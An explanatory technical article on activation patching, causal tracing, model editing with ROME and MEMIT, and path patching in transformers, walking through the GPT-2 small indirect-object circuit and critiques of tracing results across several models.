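# Activation patching and causal tracing, from GPT-2 small to 70-billion-parameter models

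## What is activation patching, and what is a circuit?

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the values it computes along the way. The experimenter then runs the network on a second input and replaces some of the activations with the saved ones. If the output changes, the part of the network where they were replaced carries information that distinguishes the two inputs. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. Researchers mostly apply it to language models, usually to look for a circuit, which is a set of the model's components and the connections between them that carries out a particular behaviour.

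Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation or causal tracing, among other names. Causal tracing fits better as the name of one variant, which corrupts the input with random noise.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that has become a standard test subject, the list has 768 numbers.

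That vector is the start of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Each layer takes the stream's current contents as input and adds its output back to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

A layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. The attention part consists of heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small and 144 in all, which move information from one token position to another. A head computes a query at the position where it writes, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. The match between the query and each key determines how much weight the head gives to that key's position. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, passed through one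 more matrix. The MLP works on one position at a time, passing the stream through a row of neurons, typically four for every dimension of the stream.

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final position and converts it into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

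The additive structure of the residual stream makes patching convenient because an experimenter can replace one head's contribution without changing anything else at that depth. But every later layer then computes from the altered stream, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the results.

### One patch, step by step

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda works through a pair of prompts that has become the usual teaching example. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the right completion becomes "John". The task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The measure of behaviour is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

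GPT-2 small does this well. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran it on 100,000 such sentences and found a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which beat the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A patching experiment on the pair then goes as follows (the numbers are invented, for round arithmetic):

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The logit difference is +3.
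2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place (say, the residual stream at the second-clause name, on entry to layer 5) replace the value with the one from the clean run. Let all later layers compute as usual.
4. Read off the new logit difference. If it is +1.5, the patch has recovered 4.5 of the 6 logits that separate the two runs, a score of 0.75.
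5. Repeat for every other place of interest.

Step 4 scales the scores so that the corrupted run gets 0 and the clean run gets 1, though scores can fall outside that range. When Nanda patched the residual stream of GPT-2 small in this way at each layer and token, the early layers showed an effect only at the second-clause name, where the prompts differ. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moved to the final token, where the model makes its prediction, without appearing at any token in between.

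The sweep shows where the model holds the information about which name comes second, but not what the model computes from it. It also does not show how the model recognises English or predicts that a name should come next, because both prompts use those mechanisms equally and the effects cancel out. Matched prompts are meant to cancel out what they share, but this means that the choice of pair determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Activations from the same phrase in Italian locate where the model stores the language of the prompt, while activations from "The Louvre is in" locate where it handles the landmark.

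For IOI, the main alternative is to replace the names with three unrelated ones, as in "Alice and Bob ... Charlie". No name repeats, so the corrupted prompt has no right answer. Patching then also identifies the components that detect the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes to the prompt for exploring and broad ones for confirming a finished hypothesis.

### Why the metric matters

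Logit difference is one choice among several. The others can give a different picture of the same patch, because probability is an exponential function of the logits. Suppose that a patch adds exactly 2 to the logit of the right token and changes no other logit. What this looks like depends on where the token started:

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in logit | Change in probability | Change in log probability |
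|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | +2 | +0.6 points | +1.99 |
| 27% | 73% | +2 | +46 points | +1.00 |
| 99% | 99.9% | +2 | +0.9 points | +0.01 |

Measured by probability, the component looks decisive in the middle row and negligible in the other two, although it did the same thing each time. Log probability captures the effect in the top row but saturates once the model is already confident. Accuracy is cruder still, since it registers a patch only if the patch moves the right token into first place. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for a transformer because components add vectors to the residual stream, and each added vector changes a logit difference by a roughly fixed amount. Taking a difference also cancels the effect of components that raise both names equally, such as a head that raises the logits of names in general.

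*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates another weakness of probability as a metric, using GPT-2 small. Two heads in the model push against the right name. The right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. One head scored −0.022, short of the detection threshold of about −0.027. Using three unrelated names reduced the starting probability to 0.0005, and probability then detected neither head, while logit difference still detected both.

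Logit difference can mislead too. It rises whether the right answer's logit goes up or the wrong one's goes down, so a patch that merely damages the model can look like a partial repair. On a symmetric pair such as John and Mary, setting all the logits to zero would score as a 50% repair. Looking at each name's logit separately reveals this. Probability can also be useful. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, points out that probabilities allow comparison between models whose logits have different scales, and distinguish a change specific to the answer tokens from a shift across the whole vocabulary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, which takes almost no compute compared with the run itself, and trusting logit difference most when the metrics give different results.

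### Noising, denoising and ablation

The procedure above, called denoising, puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run to test whether the clean values they replace are necessary for the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can find different components, as a simple case from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose that a late component produces the right output only if two earlier heads both supply their signal. Noising either head breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising either head alone restores nothing, because the other is still corrupted. If instead either head's signal is enough, denoising finds both heads, while noising finds neither because the intact head still supplies the signal. Real models have both heads that depend on earlier heads and heads that duplicate one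 another.

A successful denoising patch finds a cross-section of the circuit, and the rest of the circuit may lie upstream. For example, suppose a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The circuit cannot work without the head, but denoising the neuron alone fully restores the answer because the neuron's clean value already includes the effects of all the clean computation before it.

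Ablation is the older and blunter relative of noising. It removes a component's information without necessarily using a second prompt, and comes in three common forms:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant, and zero is an arbitrary departure from it.
- Mean ablation sets the output to its average over some set of prompts. This removes what varies across the set (which name a head outputs, for instance) and keeps what is constant (that it outputs a name).
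- Resample ablation uses the value from another actual prompt, and is noising under another name.

Mean ablation requires choosing which prompts to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names, because every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name and averaging over those would have preserved information about the repetition. The mean may also be a value that no input would produce. A resampled value comes from a real run, but on a different sentence from the one the rest of the model is processing.

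### Nodes, edges and circuits

Researchers describe circuits by treating the model as a graph. A node is a component (an attention head, an MLP or a single neuron), often at one particular token position. An edge is a direct connection from one node to a later one. The residual stream creates many edges, because whatever a head adds to it is available to every later layer. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, even without distinguishing between token positions or between connections to the later head's queries, keys and values.

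Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. They test a proposed circuit by ablating every node outside it and running what is left. The circuit is faithful if it still behaves like the full model, complete if it contains every node the model uses for the behaviour, and minimal if it contains no unnecessary nodes.

This definition leaves several questions open. It takes whole components as nodes, whereas earlier work on image models used features, meaning directions in a network's internal space that correspond to recognisable concepts. It also ties a circuit to the prompts used to find it, and a head that copies names in IOI sentences may do something quite different in other text. Nanda admits to having no crisp definition and gives an example that is hard to classify. If a model has a separate neuron for each capital letter that can follow a full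 stop, it is unclear whether those neurons form one circuit or 26.

### Direct and total effects

A component can influence the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. Its total effect includes all of these routes, and its direct effect is the part that no later component mediates.

A graph of three nodes shows the difference between a total effect and a direct effect. A feeds B directly and also feeds C, which feeds B, with C = 3A and B = 2A + C. In the clean run A is 2, so C is 6 and B is 10. In the corrupted run all three are 0. The experimenter then puts the corrupted value of A into the clean run. If C recomputes, B falls from 10 to 0, so the total effect of A on B is 10. If the experimenter holds C at its clean value of 6, B falls only to 6, so the direct effect is 4 and the remaining 6 passes through C.

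The direct effect can be larger than the total effect. If the rule for C is changed to C = 4.5 − 1.5A, C rises when A falls. B is 5.5 in the clean run, and replacing A's value with 0 lowers it to 4.5. The total effect is 1, while the direct effect is still 4, because C makes up most of the loss. This is called self-repair. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the right name when the heads that normally copy it are removed.

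In a real model, an ordinary patch measures the total effect. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes how to measure the direct effect on the output by subtracting the component's output from the residual stream just before the final normalisation in the corrupted run, and adding its clean output instead. This happens after the last layer, so the change cannot affect the output through later components. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. Logit attribution estimates the direct effect from a single run by projecting the component's output onto the vocabulary. Path patching confines a patch to chosen routes, so it can also measure effects on components in the middle of the model.

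Noising and denoising a node give the same score when effects add up, but not when they interact. Suppose that A and C also reinforce each other, so that B = 2A + C + AC/4, with C = 3A as at first. The clean value of B is 13. Noising C (A at 2, C at 0) lowers B to 4, a loss of 9. Denoising C (A at 0, C at 6) raises B to 6, a gain of 6. The gap of 3 between the two scores is the product term AC/4, which is nonzero only when A and C both have their clean values.

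Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that, in transformers generally, noising measures what denoising measures plus an interaction term. This term can be large on IOI in GPT-2 small. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the right name to the output, has an effect of 2.575 logits by denoising, the largest of all 144 heads, but 0.294 by noising, which ranks twelfth.

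### Where the idea came from

These distinctions come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (1992), Robins and Greenland showed that the usual way of separating direct from indirect effects, adjusting statistically for the intermediate variable, can be biased. They also showed that even a randomised trial cannot separate the two without special assumptions. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, reposted 2013), Pearl then gave general definitions that work in nonlinear systems.

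In Pearl's example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin also affects the disease. To isolate the part of the drug's effect that comes from the aspirin, one would withhold the drug and give each patient the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it. If Y(x, z) is the outcome under treatment x and aspirin level z, and Z(x) is the aspirin a patient takes under treatment x, the natural indirect effect of moving from no treatment x* to treatment x is the average of Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)). The natural direct effect is the average of Y(x, Z(x*)) − Y(x*, Z(x*)), the difference the drug makes when each patient's aspirin is held at its untreated level.

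Natural indirect effects can almost never be measured directly in patients, because nobody can observe the same person both treated and untreated, but they are routine to measure in a neural network. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) made this point and applied the method to GPT-2. The prompt corresponds to the patient, an edit to the prompt is the treatment, and a neuron or attention head is the mediator, the variable through which the treatment acts. Measuring the natural indirect effect then amounts to a denoising patch, which leaves the prompt unchanged and gives one component the value it would have had under the edit.

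They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6, and then measured how much of effects like this one passed through each component. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, changing the attention of just 10 heads in GPT-2 small had as much effect as changing all 144 at once.

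The meaning of "direct effect" changed somewhat between this study and later circuit work. Vig and colleagues use it for the effect of the prompt edit on the output that doesn't pass through the chosen component. In circuit analysis, it means the component's own effect on the output, excluding anything that passes through later components.

Vig and colleagues also found that the heads hardly interacted. The sum of their separate indirect effects came within about 11% of the effect of changing all the heads together. A different result surprised them in such a nonlinear system. The total effect of an edit was close to the sum of its direct and indirect effects, which can happen only if the interaction term is small. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the small term to the prompts. The term shrinks as the activations move less, and the edit in the pronoun sentences, which changed only "she"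 to "he", moves them very little. On IOI in GPT-2 small, noising and denoising rank the heads almost identically when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names (a rank correlation of 0.919). With three unrelated names the correlation drops to 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium, a model three times the size, to 0.15.

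## What did causal tracing show in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX?

Vig and colleagues changed a word in the prompt and followed the effect through the model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues used random noise instead, to investigate where in a model a fact such as the location of the Space Needle comes from. They named the procedure causal tracing. Most of their results concern GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. In an appendix, they replicated the traces on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), two open models from the research group EleutherAI.

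### The three runs

Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The prompt supplies the first two, as in "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the object is the right next word, "Seattle". Each trace takes three kinds of run:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves the hidden state (the contents of the residual stream) at every token and layer.
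2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of all the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The other words stay intact.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, the subject is just as noisy, but the experimenter puts back the clean hidden state at one token and one layer.

They repeat this with ten samples of noise for each prompt. If P[o] is the probability of the right object o in the clean run, P\*[o] its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*,h[o] its probability when the clean state h is back in place, then

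total effect = P[o] − P\*[o]

indirect effect of h = P\*,h[o] − P\*[o]

Causal tracing is denoising with probability as the metric. With noise instead of a second prompt, the experimenter does not have to find another subject with the same number of tokens.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

For the main experiment, Meng and colleagues collected 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL could complete. They had the model continue factual prompts and kept those where the right object appeared in its output before any other capitalised word. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.47% in the corrupted ones. They report the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points.

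Restoring single states recovered a large share of this at two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the final layers, which is unsurprising since the model reads its prediction from there. The other was the last token of the subject, in the middle layers. Restoring one hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (In the appendix, Meng and colleagues put the restored probability at this spot at 15.0%, which would be a gain of only 6.5 points. They give the same figure for a different experiment on MLPs, so one of the numbers may be a slip.)

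It makes sense that the last subject token matters, because a GPT model processes text from left to right and the last piece of "Needle" is the first position at which the whole name is available. But restoring a hidden state does not show which earlier layers supplied the useful part. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention layers separately. Restoring one layer at a time generally had negligible effects, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once, from four below the chosen layer to five above it.

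With these windows, MLPs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, and attention there recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last word of the prompt, where a window centred on layer 32 raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%, a gain of about 8 points.

The averages hide considerable variation between facts. Restoring the best fixed MLP window raised the probability of the right answer to 15.0%, but choosing the best window separately for each fact raised it to 23.6%, close to the clean value. Taking a maximum always inflates the result somewhat, but individual traces do differ. In some names, the informative word comes first. For "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi" and the last word hardly mattered. For "Windows Media Player" it was "Windows", and for "Madame de Montesson" it was "Madame".

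### Freezing the MLPs

The measured effect of restoring a state includes whatever later layers add in response. To isolate the MLPs' share, Meng and colleagues recorded the MLP outputs at the last subject token during the corrupted run. They then restored a clean hidden state as before, but kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at the recorded values. The restored state could then influence the answer only through paths that bypassed those MLPs.

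States in the lowest layers lost their effect, evidently because they had helped only after later MLPs transformed them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, as one would expect if the necessary MLP computation had already happened by then. Freezing the attention layers produced no such transition. This test is better evidence for the MLPs' role than the windows are, because it shows that the effect of the early states depends on the MLPs.

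From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs receive an encoding of the subject and output facts about it. In this mechanism, the outputs accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in higher layers copies the total to the last token. They also conjectured that any of the middle-layer MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

### GPT-J and GPT-NeoX

For the larger models, Meng and colleagues reused the GPT-2 XL prompts but dropped those where the larger model predicted a different object. They adjusted the noise to the size of each model's embeddings, setting it to 0.025 for GPT-J and 0.03 for GPT-NeoX. GPT-J has 28 layers and GPT-NeoX has 44, both fewer than GPT-2 XL, although both models have more parameters.

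GPT-J and GPT-NeoX showed the same overall pattern as GPT-2 XL. Both had an early site at the last subject token, where MLPs played a large role, and attention dominated at the last token of the prompt. GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large also showed this pattern, although the peak layer varied from model to model.

The main difference from GPT-2 XL was that attention at the last subject token had a stronger effect in the first few layers of GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Meng and colleagues suggested that attention might store more of the facts in these models, or that a shallower model might have to gather the words of the subject's name within a layer or two. They also found that restoring states before the last subject token could lower the probability of the right answer in GPT-NeoX, whereas this had little effect in smaller models.

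Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) applied the freezing test to GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They traced 501 facts that the model predicted correctly, again with ten noise samples and ten-layer windows, and again found strong attention effects in the earliest layers. But freezing attention at the last subject token barely changed the effects of restored states, while freezing the MLPs reduced them sharply up to about layer 8. This favours the second explanation, that early attention assembles the name and the MLPs then retrieve the fact. It is also stronger evidence for GPT-J than the appendix traces alone.

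### Does a trace show where to edit?

Both studies used tracing to choose which weights to change, and offered the success of the edits as evidence that the traces were right. The first introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which replaces one fact by altering one MLP. The method treats the second of the MLP's two weight matrices, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector of neuron activations at the subject's last token, and the value Wk is what the MLP adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches by gradient descent for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and then changes the matrix to

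Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying Ŵ by k gives exactly v\*. C holds statistics on the keys the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text. Including its inverse minimizes the change to other stored values.

In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the new object more probable than the old one in 100% of test cases, and in 96.4% when Meng and colleagues reworded the prompt. They tried edits at every combination of layer and token, and those at the last subject token in the middle layers worked best. Edits at layer 18, next to the centre of the strongest MLP window, generalised best to reworded prompts. MEMIT, the method of the second study, spreads many edits over layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J and 6 to 10 in GPT-NeoX. In GPT-J, edits to late MLPs with low traced effects did considerably worse.

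These comparisons average over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether the trace of a particular fact predicts the best layer for editing it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J with windows of five MLP layers, and applied ROME to each fact at nine layers. Their main measure of success was how much the edit raised the new object's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

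In GPT-J, the tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well editing that layer would change a fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example at layers 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers still changed them.

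ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to predict, and the layer figure probably reflects that one failure more than anything else. However, Hase and colleagues found much the same outcome when they measured success on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they tried GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other editing methods. They also designed tasks that resembled tracing more closely. In the closest, Fact Forcing, the edit had to make the model give the right answer from a noisy subject. Tracing did predict success on this task, but it explained only about 3% more of the variance than the choice of layer.

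Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where information is present during a run, while editing shows where a change would alter the output. They do not conclude that the traces are wrong. The two locations can differ because layers add to a shared stream, so an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. Their result fits the conjecture that any middle MLP could hold a given fact, but it is harder to reconcile with using an individual trace to choose which layer to edit. Averaged traces do seem to identify a useful region and, more clearly, a useful token.

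Part of the trouble may be that individual traces are unstable. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports a peak at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for one beginning "You can find", and at layer 20 for one calling the tower an iconic structure. This is only one fact, but a peak that moves eight layers when the prompt is reworded is unlikely to be a precise guide to where to edit.

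A successful edit is also weak evidence that the behaviour was located at the edited place. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. With a standard edit, 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness worked much better than random ones. Once Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random sets of 16 heads often worked just as well. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. These experiments involved heads and truthfulness rather than MLPs and facts, but they weaken the inference from ROME's success to the proposed mechanism, though the freezing test does not depend on that inference.

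### Does the noise create the peak?

The other main criticism concerns how the prompts are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda repeated the GPT-2 XL experiment with real subjects in place of noise, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 pairs of prompts and restored five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. With noise, they found the familiar peak around layer 16. With replaced subjects, the peak no longer stood out in either probability or logit difference. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replaced subjects.

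They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that did not occur in training, so that its other mechanisms no longer work when a value is restored. Their evidence comes from the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. In clean runs, the heads that copy the right name give it an average attention weight of 0.58. Swapping the names preserves this pattern with the roles reversed, while adding noise to the repeated name splits the attention between the two names, with weights of 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that guide the copying heads recovers the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean run), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

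Meng and colleagues had already tried other kinds of corruption. In separate tests, they drew noise from a uniform distribution, matched it to the mean and covariance of real embeddings, and corrupted an extra token after the subject. The early site still appeared each time. However, all of these tests used noise, so they do not show what would happen with a real alternative subject. Reducing the noise from three standard deviations to one made the total effect too small to trace, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the method is highly sensitive to the amount of noise.

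Zhang and Nanda say they are not claiming that the noise results are illusory. For some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave more concentrated MLP effects than noise did. The two corruptions also remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum still leaves a famous European landmark in the prompt, so a patch has less to restore. Some of the difference in peak height may come from this rather than from a fault in the noise. Still, if a sharp peak depends on the type of corruption, it is weak evidence that a fact is stored in particular layers. The freezing tests also used noise, so they have the same weakness.

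Restoring a window of layers exaggerates the peak further. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring several MLP layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each one separately. Under noise, the joint peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three, five and ten layers. The layers may perform a computation together that none can perform alone, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. In either case, the 6.6 points that Meng and colleagues found came from restoring ten layers together and cannot be divided among them.

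Even the emphasis on the last subject token depends partly on the metric. Zhang and Nanda divided the summed MLP effects at that token by those at the subject's middle tokens. When they corrupted the subject with noise, the ratio was 1.74 using probability but 0.77 using logit difference, so the middle tokens had more effect under logit difference. When they replaced the subject with another, the last token had more effect under both metrics, with ratios of 4.33 and 1.22. Some newer work has changed the metric accordingly. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026), which traces models that route each token through a few of many MLPs, uses the logit difference between the true object and a false one.

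### Traces of newer models

GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX are closely related models, so for some time it was unclear whether the MLP pattern extended beyond that family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models of up to 14 billion parameters, using 100 correctly completed facts. GPT models and Meta's LLaMA models mostly showed the same early MLP effects. Alibaba's Qwen models, and DeepSeek models built on them, also had strong effects in early attention layers.

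They then repeated the freezing test on the layers where each model's effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared:

| Model | Loss with attention frozen | Loss with MLPs frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the Qwen-based models depend on MLPs as heavily as the others do. Choe and colleagues rejected that interpretation, arguing that information can take other routes around frozen attention. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token. In the Qwen-based models, zeroing early attention left substantially fewer words related to the subject among the top predictions. They concluded that these models store many facts in early attention.

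The same results also fit the MEMIT study's account of GPT-J. If early attention assembles the subject's name, removing that attention would prevent recall even if every fact were stored in the MLPs. Zeroing therefore cannot show whether early attention stores facts or prepares the input needed to retrieve them. The results also do not divide neatly by model family, since GPT-2 Large showed strong early attention effects and LLaMA-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the zeroing test.

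Two studies from 2026 found the MLP site again. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduced the traces and the freezing test on Gemma-2-2B, where the effects of freezing MLPs and freezing attention differed most at layers 3 to 10. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, traced LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words using context from both sides instead of predicting the next word. All four had an early MLP site at the last subject token, though it was weaker and more diffuse in the diffusion models. Qwen again showed a secondary effect in early attention. The best layers to edit overlapped with the traced site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by testing them directly.

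Park and Jo also found the site using gradients, which estimate how the output would respond to a small change in each internal value. Meng and colleagues had tried this in 2022 with integrated gradients, which average gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual value, but their maps were scattered and did not pick out the last subject token or the middle MLPs. Meng and colleagues plotted only the size of the integrated gradient at each state, whereas Park and Jo multiplied each activation by its gradient, which is closer to how later gradient methods estimate the effect of a patch.

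## How did path patching find the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small?

Causal tracing can show that a value at some token and layer affects the answer, but not which later components use it. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to find those connections. They used it to identify a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for the IOI task, completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". (The abstract in the ICLR 2023 conference listing for Wang and colleagues gives 28 heads, but the paper itself lists 26.)

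The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects, each a single token so that positions lined up across prompts. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of 49%, but most of the experiments measure the difference between the two names' logits, so the circuit explains only why the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

Wang and colleagues concluded that the circuit solves the task with roughly this procedure: list the names so far, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They worked backward from the logits, first finding the heads that affect them directly and then looking for the heads that affect those heads.

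### Path patching, step by step

Path patching needs two prompts, a sender and one or more receivers. In this study the original prompt is an IOI sentence. The new prompt is the version with three unrelated names ("Alice and Bob ... Charlie"). The sender is one attention head. A receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the residual stream after the last layer. The procedure takes four runs:

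1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from run 1. Hold every other head at its output from run 2, but let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Record the value that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, with the sender back to normal. Put the recorded value in at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and read off the logit difference.

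Path patching measures the sender's effect on the output through the receiver. It blocks routes from the sender to the receiver that pass through other heads, then lets the receiver's changed input affect later layers normally. Suppose the sender is a head in layer 8 and the receiver is the query of a head in layer 9. If the logit difference falls, the first head affects the answer by changing where the second one attends. An ordinary patch would measure the first head's total effect, which also includes its effects through all the other heads in layers 9 to 11.

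The copied values come from a prompt without a right answer, so this is a form of noising. A large drop means the path is necessary. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They call an effect direct if it passes through no other attention head. It may still pass through MLPs, which recompute in run 3, so their direct effect is broader than what logit attribution measures.

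### The general form

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths through a network. They first rewrite the network so that every path has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

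The input reaches the output by four paths, so the rewritten network has four copies of it:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares it. With an input of 1, the model's output is 12. Setting x₃ to 0 changes only the path through both layers, and the model's output becomes 4. An ordinary patch that replaces f₀'s output with the one it gives for an input of 0 also changes x₁, and the model's output becomes 2.

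In this framework a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter. The experimenter feeds a different prompt into all the other paths and measures how far the output moves. The average movement is the average unexplained effect (AUE). Dividing it by the average total effect (ATE), which is the movement when every path receives the different prompt, gives

proportion explained = 1 − AUE/ATE

In the example, the hypothesis that the path through both layers does not matter leaves 8 of 12 unexplained, so it explains only 33%.

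According to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, causal tracing can be seen as a special case in which the second input is a noisy copy of the first. They compared the two methods on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 tends to complete with a larger number. Adding noise to the number as input to head 5.6 in GPT-2 small (head 6 in layer 5, counting from zero) lowered the probability of any number as the completion from 88.1% to 82.5%. Feeding the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The noise seems to have disrupted the information that the token was a number, which a matched prompt preserves.

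### The heads that write the answer

The finished circuit has seven classes of head. The table lists them in the order the model uses them, with token positions from the John and Mary example.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | Copy information about the preceding "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
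| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Attend to "and", the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers fail |

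The circuit includes 18% of the model's attention heads but uses each one only at particular token positions, so it contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs.

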